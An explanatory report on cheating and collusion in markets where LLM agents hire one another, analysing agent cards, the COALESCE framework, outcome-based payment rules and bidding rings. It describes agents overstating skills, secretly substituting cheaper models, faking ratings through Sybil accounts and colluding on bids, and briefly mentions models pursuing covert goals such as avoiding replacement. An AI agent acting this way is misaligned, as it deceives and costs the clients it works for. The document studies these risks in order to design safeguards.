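# Collusion and manipulation in markets where AI agents hire one another

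## How agents buy and sell subtasks, and where cheating can enter

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model (LLM) that plans a task and carries it out over many steps, using software tools. Some agents pass parts of a task to other agents. If the second agent belongs to a different company, that company will usually want payment. In this trade, the client is the agent that pays for a subtask, and the contractor is the agent that does it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a paper on how to pay contractors, predicts that orchestrating programs will outsource specialised subtasks on open markets, either to save on computation or to get expertise they lack.

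The client in such a market can't inspect the contractor to see how capable it is, and mostly can't watch it work. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates to another that knows more and may have different goals. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the same analysis fits an LLM that supervises other LLMs. Much of their case rests on evidence that models sometimes pursue covert goals of their own. In a paid market, the conflict can arise without such goals. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, point out that an agent may act against its client simply because its developers trained it to maximise the developers' profit.

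### Agent Cards and the older model of bidding

Agents from different makers can already hand work to one another through a shared protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and donated to the Linux Foundation that June. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a builder's guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, reports that version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations now support the protocol. The foundation took in the project in August 2026. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that lists its own skills and how to reach it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes it a design principle that agents work together on the basis of "declared capabilities", without sharing their plans, memory or tools.

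Programs bid for tasks long before LLMs existed. In R. G. Smith's Contract Net Protocol of 1980, a manager program broadcasts a task, contractor programs send bids, and the manager picks a winner, which does the work and reports back. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, notes that this tradition largely assumed that agents were cooperative and that their stated competence was accurate and stable. That assumption is reasonable when one laboratory owns all the programs, but poor when they belong to strangers who pay each other for work.

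*COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) describes a full hiring cycle for LLM agents, built to run on top of A2A. It is a proposed framework rather than a working marketplace, but it is detailed enough to follow a job through. Suppose the job is to review a supplier contract, an example that Mittal uses. The client splits the review into subtasks and decides that summarising the indemnification clauses (who compensates whom if something goes wrong) might be worth outsourcing. It writes a specification with a budget, a deadline and criteria for judging the result. It then fetches the Agent Cards of possible contractors, works out what each would really cost, and either hires the best one or does the work itself. After delivery, the client checks the summary against its criteria, pays, and may update the contractor's reputation score, which is computed from past ratings and which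 later clients use to judge the contractor.

### Overstated skill

Cheating can first enter through the card, where an agent lists its skills. In the guide's second part, Ghumare describes an A2A skill as a name with tags and some examples. Mittal points out that a card has no field for how often the agent gets the task right, when it performs worse, or what evidence supports the claim. A reliable agent and one that overstates its skill can therefore publish identical cards.

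Existing checks on agent cards cover format and tampering, not whether the claims are true. Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* explains that Google's Agent Registry compares an uploaded card with the A2A format and indexes its skills for keyword search. A false claim in the right format therefore passes. An agent can also sign its card cryptographically, which lets a client detect tampering, for instance by an impostor who copies a trusted card and changes only the address to which clients send work. But the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key, since that organisation can sign a false card.

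COALESCE uses a skill score in addition to the card. Bhatt and colleagues give typical weights of 30% for the overlap between required and declared skills, 50% for the similarity between the task and a numerical profile of the contractor's abilities, and 20% for past performance on similar work. A contractor needs a score of 0.7 to qualify. The profile may rest on the contractor's self-assessment, and if it does, a contractor that describes itself as a perfect match but has no history scores 0.8 and qualifies. Bhatt and colleagues also propose a separate engine to verify skills through benchmarks and cryptographic proofs, and the framework's protection against false claims depends almost entirely on it.

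Economists call this problem adverse selection. It arises before hiring, because the client cannot observe a contractor's skill or cost. Left alone, it can lower quality across the market, an argument Mittal borrows from George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars, the "market for lemons". Clients who can't tell good contractors from bad ones offer everybody a price that fits the average. A contractor that spends money on better models and careful testing earns no more than one that merely claims to, so it stops spending or leaves, and average quality drops. In Mittal's model, good contractors stay as long as the average price beats what they could earn elsewhere, but they still have no reason to invest in being good. All of this is theory, and Mittal says he has measured no live system.

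### How a false claim turns a decision round

COALESCE's cost formula makes it possible to put a price on a lie. For each contractor that it considers, the client adds up

$$K = P + D + C + I + R + W$$

where $K$ is the full cost of hiring, $P$ the contractor's price, $D$ the cost of sending the data back and forth, $C$ that of checking the result, $I$ that of fitting it into the larger job, $R$ the risk of a bad outcome and $W$ the cost of waiting. The risk term is

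$$R = V \times [1 - (1 - f)(1 - s)(1 - q)]$$

Here $V$ is the value of the task, $f$ the chance that the contractor fails to deliver, $s$ the chance that the hire causes a security breach, and $q$ the chance that the work is poor. If these three events are independent, the bracket is the chance that at least one happens. The formula treats the whole value of the task as lost if any of them does.

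The numbers in this example are invented. The indemnification summary is worth \$10 to the client, which could produce it itself for \$3.00. A contractor quotes \$1.20, and communication, verification, integration and waiting add \$0.40. The client estimates a 5% chance of failure, a 1% chance of a breach and a 3% chance of poor work. It bases the 3% on the contractor's card, which describes a specialist in contract law, but the contractor does poor work on 20% of such jobs.

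| | True quality risk | Claimed quality risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of poor work | 20% | 3% |
| Price and handling | \$1.60 | \$1.60 |
| Risk term | \$2.48 | \$0.88 |
| Total cost of hiring | \$4.08 | \$2.48 |
| Client's own cost | \$3.00 | \$3.00 |
| Decision | Do it itself | Hire |

The client thinks it is saving \$0.52, but on average it loses \$1.08, because the lie changed only the estimate and not the work. To win this job honestly, the contractor would have had to cut its price from \$1.20 to about \$0.12, so the false claim helps it far more than any plausible discount would. Even a moderate lie would work, because the client will hire the contractor if it estimates the quality risk at anything below about 8.5%.

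Oddly, the formula has no counterpart on the client's side. COALESCE computes the cost of doing the work in-house from computing, memory, energy, hardware wear and the value of other jobs forgone, but it adds nothing for the chance that the client botches the summary. This omission tilts the comparison against outsourcing and makes a low risk estimate even more valuable to a contractor that wants the work.

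Contractors can also manipulate prices, and they may do it together. Collusion is coordination among some participants, by agreement or by tacit adjustment, that profits them at the expense of the client or the market. A bidding ring is a group of contractors that coordinate their bids to raise the price. COALESCE has no formal auction, but a contractor's price rises when demand is high relative to available capacity. Contractors that agree to hold capacity back could therefore push prices up without having to agree on a price.

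### After the hire

Once the contractor has the job, the client faces a different problem, called moral hazard, which arises because the client cannot observe the contractor's effort. Zhang and colleagues put both problems into one small model. A contractor has a type $\theta$ (how able it is) and chooses an action $a$ (how much effort it puts in), and the job produces a value $Z(\theta, a)$ that also depends on luck. The client sees neither $\theta$ nor $a$, so it can only make the payment depend on the result, $p(Z)$. The contractor keeps $p(Z) - c(\theta, a)$, where $c$ is the cost of its effort, so it profits from any computation it can skip without visibly affecting $Z$. Payment rules can reduce this temptation, but only through how they tie payment to $Z$.

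A contractor that uses an LLM can easily take shortcuts. It can bill for a strong model while running a cheaper one, which is called model substitution. Nothing in an A2A exchange exposes this, because the protocol hides the contractor's model by design. The contractor can also skip steps that nobody will check. If the client pays by the token (the small unit of text in which LLM companies measure use), Zhang and colleagues note that the contractor instead gains by making its answers longer than necessary.

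Clients don't watch everything a contractor does because, according to Rauba and colleagues, the contractor would have to expose every tool call, retrieved document and reasoning trace, and the client would have to process it all. An LLM can read only so much text at once and tends to lose track of details in very long inputs. Some of the contractor's computation never appears as text. A client that checked every step would also lose much of the benefit of delegating. The status messages in A2A don't help much either, because the contractor's own server marks the task as completed, so the client learns only that the contractor has stopped working.

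A contractor may subcontract part of the job, so errors can also pass from one agent to the next. Mittal calculates that if three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time. Each agent may have returned a fluent answer with no sign of trouble.

The client can cheat too. In COALESCE, the client judges the work and starts the payment only if it is satisfied. A dishonest client can claim that a good summary failed the check, then keep both the summary and the money. It can also threaten a bad rating to demand a lower price after delivery. Bhatt and colleagues mention a possible dispute procedure but don't design one, and A2A leaves payment to other protocols.

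Mittal proposes that third parties test contractors and publish signed, repeatable results, but clients then have to trust the testers. He concedes that a contractor and its tester can still profit from colluding until clients have collected enough results of their own to notice. Audits and bonds make this collusion less profitable but don't eliminate it.

The last step of the cycle is the rating. COALESCE would keep ratings on a blockchain, which makes them hard to alter later but doesn't prevent false ones from being entered. The easiest way to enter false ratings is with Sybil identities, which are several market accounts that one party secretly runs. COALESCE's reliability score is roughly the share of successful jobs, with two starting constants that give a newcomer a middling value, and it fades over time. With both constants set to 1 and fading ignored, a new account scores 0.50. A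 contractor that has succeeded in 2 jobs out of 10 scores 0.25, so it can double its score by abandoning its account and opening another. If it then uses other accounts it controls to buy eight small jobs from the new account and rates them all as successes, the new account scores 0.90.

### Lies and honest mistakes

A contractor that overstates its skill may believe its own claim, because LLMs judge their own competence badly. Mittal calls the resulting fault "confident-wrong", meaning that the agent returns a fluent, false answer and gives no sign of doubt. Zhang and colleagues likewise assume that an agent doesn't fully know its own ability and has to learn it through costly trials. In the worked example above, the client loses \$1.08 whether or not the contractor knew about its 20%.

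But the two cases call for different remedies. Much of the economics of contracts is about finding rules that are incentive compatible, meaning that no participant gains by misreporting what it privately knows. Such a rule can get a contractor to report what it believes. If the contractor sincerely but wrongly believes that it does poor work 3% of the time, it will report 3% even under a perfect rule, and the client will hire it and lose money. Testing the contractor on jobs with known answers catches the error whether the contractor is lying or mistaken. Asking a second agent is of limited help, since models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

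Mittal describes overclaiming as a sincere error, but in his formal model each contractor observes its true type and then chooses what to advertise, so overclaiming there is lying. His results about when contractors benefit from advertising honestly apply to contractors that know how good they are, and it isn't clear how far they extend to contractors that don't.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which models a labour market for AI agents whose ability at each task is hidden, describes moral hazard as hard to quantify because researchers still dispute whether an AI can lie or cheat for its own gain. Clients can be cheated either way, because the company that owns the contractor can write a false agent card or swap the model without the contractor intending anything.

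### What COALESCE's savings are worth

Bhatt and colleagues report that outsourcing cut costs by an average of 41.8% across 239 simulation runs. In a trial on 240 tasks such as financial document analysis and risk assessment, with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the contractors, they report a cut of 20.3%. These figures don't hold up well, though if they did, they would be a good reason to expect agents to hire one another in large numbers.

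The simulation contains no LLMs. It draws its agents' skills, prices and completion times from probability distributions that Bhatt and colleagues chose, so the 41.8% figure depends on those choices as much as on anything else.

A more serious problem is that the trial's reported 20.3% saving is very hard to reconcile with its prices. The contractors charged between \$0.80 and \$2.00 per task, against a stated local cost of \$0.00002, so even the cheapest charged 40,000 times the local cost. The client outsourced 11.4% of the 240 tasks, or about 27. At \$0.80 each, those hires cost at least \$21.60, while doing all 240 tasks locally would have cost less than half a cent. The true local cost may have been much higher once hardware and forgone work are counted, as COALESCE's formula says they should be, but Bhatt and colleagues cite the \$0.00002 figure to explain why their decision rule usually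 kept tasks local. They also report savings of up to 344.4% on single tasks, which would require the contractor to pay the client.

The amount of real work is also unclear. The paper's table lists 28 confirmed calls to commercial models, the text gives four, and the conclusion gives 240. The outsourcing rate fits 28 best, which would mean that real contractors handled only a small part of the trial. Outsourcing between agents may still save money, but the 20.3% figure is not evidence that it does.

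Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation assumes contractors are perfectly reliable and report their capabilities honestly, and that it leaves out collusion, price manipulation and the hoarding of capacity. The simulation thus excludes every opportunity for cheating described above.

They also found that the framework barely worked without random hiring. In 10% of decisions, the COALESCE client picks a contractor at random to learn about ones it would otherwise never try. Without these random hires, the reported saving fell to 1.9%. In the 240-task trial, the rates of random hires and all hires were both 11.4%, which suggests that the non-random part of the decision rule led to no hires.

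Trial hires skip the 0.7 skill threshold and require only a check for basic compatibility. Bhatt and colleagues warn that adversarial agents could exploit these hires to extract information or manipulate the market. This is easier for a party that runs many accounts, known as Sybil identities. Suppose that ten honest contractors share a market with one party that runs ten accounts. A random trial hire goes to that party half the time, so it gets paid jobs from about 5% of all the client's decisions without having to meet the skill threshold.

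## What payment rules can do about false claims of skill and cost

A client that can't check a contractor's claims can still choose a payment rule under which a false claim loses the contractor money. The best-known such rule, the second-price procurement auction, deals only with claims about cost. Each contractor submits a sealed bid, the lowest bidder gets the job, and the client pays it the second-lowest bid. The client also sets a ceiling equal to what the job is worth to it.

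Under this rule a contractor does best to bid its true cost. Suppose its cost is \$20 and the lowest rival bid is \$30. Any bid below \$30 wins the job and pays \$30, while a bid above \$30 loses the job and the \$10 profit. If the lowest rival bid is \$15, the contractor can win only by bidding less than that, and it would then be paid \$15 for work that costs it \$20. Because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it is paid, it gains nothing by misstating its cost and doesn't need to guess what its rivals will bid. The drawback for the client is that, in the first case, it pays \$30 for work that costs \$20. Bidding rings can also raise the price by pushing up the second-lowest bid.

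### When the chance of success is private too

The auction assumes that every contractor will finish the job. Take a task that is worth \$100 to the client if the contractor succeeds and nothing if it fails, with two contractors, A and B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of attempting the task | \$20 | \$10 |
| Chance of success | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected value to the client | \$90 | \$60 |
| Expected surplus (value minus cost) | \$70 | \$50 |

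In an auction on cost, B wins and receives \$20. The client is left with \$40 on average, and the better contractor gets no work.

Asking for each contractor's chance of success as well, and hiring the one with the highest claimed surplus, doesn't solve the problem if contractors can profit by lying about that chance. The standard payment rule in such cases, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, pays the winner whatever its presence adds for everyone else. If both contractors are honest, A wins and receives \$90 minus B's \$50 surplus, or \$40. But if B claims a chance of 0.95, its claimed surplus rises to \$85, which beats A's \$70. B then receives \$95 minus \$70, or \$25, whether or not it succeeds, and makes a profit of \$15. Claiming a higher chance would increase that profit, so every contractor will claim to be certain of success. Once they all do, B wins and receives \$20, as in the auction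 on cost.

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) explain in *Fault tolerant mechanism design* why the standard rule fails. It works when a participant's private information affects only how much that participant likes an outcome, but a contractor's reliability also affects what the client gets.

Paying only for success doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the client offers a fixed \$40 for a finished task, B earns \$14 on average whenever it gets the job (0.6 × \$40, minus its \$10 cost), so it will still claim whatever wins it the job.

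### Paying on the outcome

The remedy that Porter and colleagues propose, and first presented at a conference in 2002, is to replace the claimed chance of success in the payment formula with what actually happens. The client still hires the contractor with the highest claimed surplus. That contractor receives the full value of the task if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and in either case it pays the runner-up's claimed surplus:

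$$\text{payment} = V\mu - \max_{k \neq j}(\hat{p}_k V - \hat{c}_k)$$

Here $V$ is the value of the finished task, $\mu$ is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, $j$ is the winner, and $\hat{p}_k$ and $\hat{c}_k$ are the success chance and cost that contractor $k$ claims. If no rival offers a positive surplus, the second term is zero.

With honest claims, A wins. It receives \$50 if it succeeds and pays \$50 if it fails, so after its cost of \$20 it earns \$20 on average. If B wins by claiming a 0.95 chance of success, it must pay A's surplus of \$70, so it receives \$30 after a success and pays \$70 after a failure. Because B succeeds only 60% of the time, it loses \$20 on average after its own cost.

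The winning contractor's expected profit is its true surplus minus the runner-up's claimed surplus, so its own claims don't affect how much it earns if it wins. A contractor therefore wants the job exactly when its true surplus exceeds every rival's claimed surplus, and an honest report wins it the job in exactly those cases. Porter and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a contractor's best strategy whatever its rivals report, that the job goes to the contractor with the highest surplus, and that neither an honest contractor nor the client ever expects to lose money.

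The client takes no risk, because it ends up with the runner-up's claimed surplus, \$50 here, whether A succeeds or fails. In effect, it sells the job to the contractor, which then owns the result. If B wins by lying, the client gets \$70 and B bears the loss.

The same shift happens in the contract-review example above, where a false card led the client to hire a contractor and lose \$1.08 on average. The client could have done that \$10 job itself for \$3.00, a surplus of \$7.00, and handling the contractor's work cost it another \$0.40. Under the outcome rule, the contractor would receive \$10 for success and pay the sum of those two amounts, \$7.40, whether or not it succeeds. If its cost is the \$1.20 it quoted, the contractor now bears the average loss of \$1.08 instead of the client.

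The rule also discourages contractors from cutting effort, because a contractor that receives the full value of a success loses that value when it fails. If A could save \$5 by skipping a check, but this cut its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8, it would lose \$10 in expected payment. Porter and colleagues point out that many of the results therefore still hold when contractors fail on purpose to save money. They leave malicious contractors, which don't care about the money, to future work.

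### What the rule takes for granted

A has to be able to pay \$50 after a failure, on top of the \$20 it has already spent. One failure wipes out the profit from more than two successes. The proofs assume that contractors care only about their average profit, which is a strong assumption for a small company. Porter and colleagues call these fines undesirable and say they don't know how to avoid them in the basic version of the rule.

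An open market makes this worse, because a contractor may abandon its account rather than pay. If B could avoid the \$70 charge this way, its false claim would earn \$8 on average (0.6 × \$30, minus \$10), and lying would be profitable again. To prevent this, the client would have to collect the money in advance as a bond.

Somebody also has to decide whether the job succeeded. If the client decides, it can call A's success a failure, keep work worth \$100, and collect \$50 from A instead of paying A \$50. It gains \$100 by lying, twice what an honest client expects to make on the job. A rule that keeps contractors honest therefore gives the client a strong reason to cheat, unless an independent party checks the work. Even if the checker is honest, a weak check means the rule rewards passing the check rather than doing good work. A contractor whose fluent but wrong summaries usually pass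 can honestly report a high chance of success and win the job.

Contractors also have to estimate their own chances of success accurately, and LLMs often don't. If B's claim of 0.95 is an honest mistake, B makes the same bid and loses the same \$20. The client is protected, but the job still goes to the worse contractor, and the two sides together are \$20 poorer than if A had been hired.

A client can also lose money when it buys subtasks that are useful only together. Suppose two pieces of work are worth \$3 as a pair and nothing separately, and only one contractor can do each piece, at no cost to itself. Each contractor then adds \$3 of value, so the rule pays each of them \$3, and the client spends \$6 to get \$3. Porter and colleagues prove that with at least two contractors and two such subtasks, no rule can at once make honesty best whatever others report, keep contractors from expecting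 a loss, always choose the best allocation, and protect the client from an expected loss.

Chains of subtasks cause a different problem, because one contractor may be unable to start until another has finished. In an example from Porter and colleagues, the second contractor in a two-step chain earns 2.5 on average if everyone is honest. But if the first contractor claims a 50% chance of success when its real chance is zero, the second never gets to start and still pays 2 every time. It would have done better by lying to stay out of the chain. Porter and colleagues can ensure only that honesty is best for each contractor as long as the others are honest.

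If the client can verify what the work cost, it can reimburse that cost and add a small share of the surplus as a bonus, which reduces both the fines and the client's losses. In one variant, the bonus is a share of the difference between the job's actual surplus and the surplus the client could have expected without that contractor. With a 1% share, A earns \$0.20 on average and risks only \$0.70, while B loses \$0.20 by making its false claim. But the incentive to be honest is tiny, so any side benefit worth more than \$0.20 would outweigh it. Model substitution also makes cost hard to verify in this market.

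### Contractors that can't pay for failure

Under limited liability, the client can withhold payment from a contractor but can't fine it. This probably fits most small software contractors better than a rule with fines. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) assumes limited liability in its model, where payments are never negative and only a success earns one. Each contractor has a private cost $c$ and a private chance of success $p$. The client knows how likely each combination of $c$ and $p$ is, asks the contractors to report theirs, hires at most one and promises it a payment for success. That contractor then decides, unobserved, whether to work, and it can't succeed if it doesn't.

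In this model, the critical value $c/p$ captures everything that matters to a contractor's incentives. It is the smallest success payment that makes the work worthwhile, which is \$22.22 for A and \$16.67 for B. B is less reliable but has the lower critical value. This is awkward because Bollini and colleagues prove that under any rule that keeps contractors honest and willing to work, a contractor must get the job at least as often when its critical value is low as when it is high.

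Suppose a single contractor is equally likely to be like A or like B, and the client can't tell which. The client would rather have A, but any success payment that attracts A also attracts B. With fines, the client could separate them by offering \$45 for success and charging \$55 for failure, because A would earn \$15 on average and B would lose \$5. Without fines, the client's best option is to offer either one \$22.22 for success, which leaves the client \$58.33 on average. If it could see which contractor it had, it would average \$60.00.

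The loss can be far larger than \$1.67. Suppose a contractor always succeeds and its cost is \$20 with probability 1/7, \$60 with probability 2/7 and \$80 with probability 4/7. A client that knew the cost would make about \$34 on average. A client that doesn't know it does best by offering \$80 every time, which earns it \$20. If it offered less, it would usually get no contractor.

The general guarantee is weak. With $N$ contractors that each have $K$ possible types, Bollini and colleagues show that the client can always secure at least $1/(NK)$ of what it would make if it could see the types but still had to pay for effort. For ten contractors with five types each, that is 2%. The client can achieve this with a very crude rule. It picks one contractor and one success payment in advance, then hires that contractor if the contractor's critical value is low enough. This works because the better-informed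 client's profit is at most a sum of $NK$ terms, one for each possible type of each contractor, and the crude rule secures the largest of them. No rule does much better in the worst cases, but the loss can be mild in an ordinary case, as the A and B example shows.

Under the optimal rule for one task, the client scores each report by the profit it promises, minus the extra pay the client must give other types to stop them from imitating it. The client then hires the contractor with the highest score, provided that score is positive. Bollini and colleagues show that a computer can find this rule quickly and that the client can make honesty the best policy whatever rivals report, at no cost to itself. But the client must know the odds of each type in advance, which is hard in a market full of new accounts. The model also treats contractors' types as independent, but contractors that run the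 same underlying LLM will tend to be good or bad at the same jobs.

With several tasks, there may be no best payment rule. Bollini and colleagues construct a case with two contractors and two tasks in which the client can always do slightly better by making certain assignments rarer and raising the success payments attached to them. They give a method that gets as close as desired to the limit when the number of contractors is fixed, but it can require promising enormous payments, which the client might not be able to make.

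Limited liability costs the employer more when a contractor can succeed without trying. Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with a gold miner whose employer sees only what the miner finds. The miner has a two-thirds chance of finding \$2,000 worth of gold by working hard and a one-third chance when shirking, and otherwise finds \$500 worth. On a flat wage the miner shirks and the employer makes \$1,000 on average. A \$100 bonus for a large find gets the miner to work and raises the employer's average to about \$1,433. However, a shirking miner would still collect an average bonus of \$33, so only half of the \$67 that a hard worker expects is a reward for effort.

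The same calculation applies when a contractor can secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one it promised. Suppose the strong model passes the client's check 90% of the time, the cheaper one passes 85% of the time, and the strong one costs \$2 more to run. The contractor then earns less on average by using the strong model unless the success payment is at least \$40.

### A penalty for missing skills

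Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, take another approach. They propose a blockchain marketplace in which, they claim, agents have no rational incentive to overstate their abilities, because a mismatch between the agent's skills and the job lowers its payoff. The payoff is

$$U = \pi R - \beta \ell - \gamma d$$

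where $\pi$ is the agent's chance of getting the job, $R$ the reward, $\ell$ its current workload and $d$ the mismatch, with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as weights. The claim depends on how the system measures $d$. It compares the job's requirements with the agent's recorded skills, and the agent writes the first version of that record itself when it registers. Claiming a missing skill therefore removes the penalty. It also raises $\pi$, because the same record feeds into the score that decides who gets the job.

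Suppose that a job pays \$10 and needs three skills, of which the agent has one, and that each missing skill costs \$1. It records 0.9 for the skill that it has and, if it is honest, 0.1 for the other two. It has one rival, with an average of 0.6 on the three skills. Neither is busy, they have equal reputations, and skill gets a weight of 1 in the score. The third and fourth rows compare the penalty as proposed with a penalty on true skill:

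| | Honest record | All three skills at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the job | 44% | 57% |
| Expected reward | \$4.42 | \$5.74 |
| Payoff, penalty on recorded skill | \$2.42 | \$5.74 |
| Payoff, penalty on true skill | \$2.42 | \$3.74 |

Under the proposed formula, the lie more than doubles the agent's payoff. If the agent's true skill could be measured, the gain would shrink but not disappear, because the penalty would be the same whatever the agent claimed and the false claim would still win it more work. It is also unclear whether any agent ever pays the penalty, since none of the core contract functions that Qi and colleagues list collects it.

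The system also has a slower defence, since it revises an agent's recorded skills after each job. If each revision gives 90% weight to the old value and 10% to the latest performance, an agent that claims 0.9 and performs at 0.1 drops below the 0.4 threshold for having the skill after ten jobs. Until then it gets work it lacks the skill to do, and it can start again under a new account.

Qi and colleagues report that in a simulation with 20 agents, the success rate rose from 80% in the first round to 94% in the fiftieth. This result doesn't bear on honesty, because the simulator computes an agent's chance of success from its recorded skills, so it would treat a falsely claimed skill as real.

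### When the client has a secret too

The outcome rule assumes that the task's value is public. If only the client knows it, the client can lie too. Suppose the client in the A and B example says the task is worth \$40 instead of \$100. The claimed surpluses fall to \$16 for A and \$14 for B. A still wins, but now receives \$26 for a success and pays \$14 for a failure. A's average profit drops from \$20 to \$2, and the client's rises from \$50 to \$68.

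No payment rule removes this problem entirely. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each keep their value or cost private, and neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worth making, then no rule can at once make honesty best for both, leave both willing to take part, complete every worthwhile deal, and run without outside money. In the standard example, value and cost are each equally likely to be anything from \$0 to \$100. Even the best rule that runs without outside money then completes a deal only if the value exceeds the cost by at least \$25, and captures about 84% of the possible gains. In a market for subtasks, a client will therefore sometimes do work itself that a contractor could have done for less, even if nobody lies.

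### Whether LLM agents respond as the theory predicts

All of these results assume that contractors act to maximise their profit. Rauba and colleagues analyse LLM systems as principal-agent problems. In their account, the system's designer chooses a decision rule, which fixes what can happen, and a transfer rule, which fixes who pays whom. These rules let the designer change how agents behave without seeing their internal workings. Rauba and colleagues suggest monitoring and outcome-based rewards to counter hidden shirking, and stronger screening and evaluation to counter false claims.

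Payments may have less effect on models with covert goals. The owner's gains or losses may not influence a model whose goal is to avoid replacement. Payment rules act on the company that owns the contractor, because the company loses money and can change the prompt or the model. Experiments can test whether the model then bids as its owner wants.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports a small test of whether agents bid truthfully in a second-price auction for buyers. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is optimal. Three agents each received a private value in the prompt, and each of two Llama models played 30 auctions. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid its exact value, 90, in all 30. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winner bid its exact value only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The agent with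 the highest value won every auction with both models.

The test is weak evidence about agents in general. It covers only two models, neither of them close to the strongest available now, and the winning value seems to have been 90 in every auction, so the 30 runs look like repetitions of one problem. In Albayaydh and Zhao's example, the next-highest value was 65. If the other agents bid about what the item was worth to them, any bid between 75 and 100 would have won at the same price, and the smaller model's mistakes cost it nothing. If the values had been closer, the same mistakes would have been expensive. Albayaydh and Zhao therefore warn that a company that watches only who wins won't notice if a change of model makes its agent bid worse.

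The agents also had an easier task than contractors would have under the outcome rule, because their prompts stated the number they should bid. A contractor has to work out its own chance of success before it can report it honestly.

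## When contractors gain by colluding

The payment rules described so far assume that each contractor decides alone what to claim. Under a second-price rule, a contractor acting alone does best by bidding its true cost, but two contractors acting together can do better. Suppose three contractors with costs of \$20, \$30 and \$50 bid for a job, and they know each other's costs. If they compete, the \$20 contractor wins and the client pays it \$30, the second-lowest bid. If the \$30 contractor agrees to stay out, the second-lowest bid becomes \$50. The client then pays \$20 more, which raises the winner's profit from \$10 to \$30, and the winner can share the increase with its partner.

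A ring of colluding contractors profits only if it includes the two with the lowest costs. If the \$20 and \$50 contractors collude, the \$30 contractor's bid still sets the price. *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) studies bidders who are buying, but the same reasoning applies to sellers.

### When a partner can break the deal

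Under the second-price rule, the \$30 contractor can't profit by taking the job for itself. The \$20 contractor still bids \$20, so the \$30 contractor would have to bid less than \$20 to win, and it would then receive \$20 for work that costs it \$30.

Under a first-price rule, the client pays the winner its own bid. The \$20 contractor now has to bid just under \$50 to get the higher price, which leaves its partner plenty of room to undercut it.

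| | Second-price rule | First-price rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price if all three compete | \$30 | Just under \$30 |
| Price with the ring | \$50 | Just under \$50 |
| Bid by the ring's winner | \$20 | Just under \$50 |
| Partner's result if it undercuts | Loses at least \$10 | Gains almost \$20 |

The partner could gain as much by undercutting as the whole ring gains by colluding. In a single auction, the \$20 contractor would have to give its partner practically all of that gain to prevent undercutting, so it would have no reason to form the ring.

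*Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) reaches a similar result for auctions in which bidders buy. A bidding ring is stable in an open ascending auction because its chosen winner can outbid any member that breaks the agreement. Rings are not stable when bids are sealed and the highest bidder pays what it bid.

Sealing the bids doesn't help if the client keeps the second-price rule. *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 1988) finds that such auctions greatly ease collusion, even if the ring's chosen winner isn't its strongest member. In the example, the ring could choose the \$30 contractor and have it bid \$0. The \$20 contractor couldn't undercut that bid, and the client would still pay \$50.

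A first-price auction gives weaker protection against collusion if the ring controls its members' bids. Marshall and Marx (2006) show in *Bidder collusion* that a ring without such control can remove all competition among its members in a second-price auction but not in a first-price one. Software contractors might gain this control by letting one shared program submit all their bids, so that no partner can undercut the others.

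In laboratory experiments with people, the first-price rule deterred collusion less than theory predicts. Hinloopen and Onderstal compared it with open bidding and found no difference in how often people formed bidding rings or broke them. In *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, Agranov and Yariv found that bidders who could only talk to one another lowered the price a little. When bidders could also pay one another, over 70% of the auctions ended near the minimum price, and the type of auction again made little difference.

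### Dividing the money

McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, also find that if members can't pay one another, they can do no better than submit identical bids. The client then has no reason to prefer one contractor, and if it picks one of the three at random, the work costs the contractor \$33.33 on average instead of \$20, so the ring wastes some of what it takes from the client. A ring that can make payments and keep newcomers out can hold an auction among its members and give the job to the cheapest.

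Graham and Marshall describe such a private auction, called a knockout, which works even if the members don't know each other's costs. Adapted to a market for jobs, the knockout has each member report its cost to an organiser, and the member with the lowest report bids on the ring's behalf. If it wins, it keeps only what the client would have paid in honest competition and gives the organiser the rest. In the example, the contractor whose cost is \$20 receives \$50, keeps \$30 and gives the organiser the other \$20. In effect, the ring runs a second-price auction among its members, so they have no reason to lie about their costs.

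The organiser pays every member an equal share of the expected gain in advance. Each member therefore does better inside the ring than outside it, whether or not it gets the job. But a contractor with five accounts in the ring would collect five shares. Human rings have a similar problem with members who contribute little. Graham and Marshall report that these rings deal with it by forming smaller rings inside the larger one.

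AI agents in a subtask market already have a way to pay one another. The winner of a contract can hire a losing partner for a small subtask at an inflated price, and the payment will look like ordinary trade.

### Threats and repeated dealing

A ring that faces a first-price rule can keep its members loyal if they expect to meet again. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, work out the simplest case. Two contractors with equal costs compete for the same kind of job in round after round. They keep the price high and each take half of the total profit, $\pi$. If one undercuts the other, it takes all of $\pi$ once, after which both bid at cost and earn nothing. Each of them values a dollar of profit in the next round at $\delta$ dollars today. Honouring the deal pays if

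$$\frac{\pi}{2}(1+\delta+\delta^2+\cdots) \geq \pi$$

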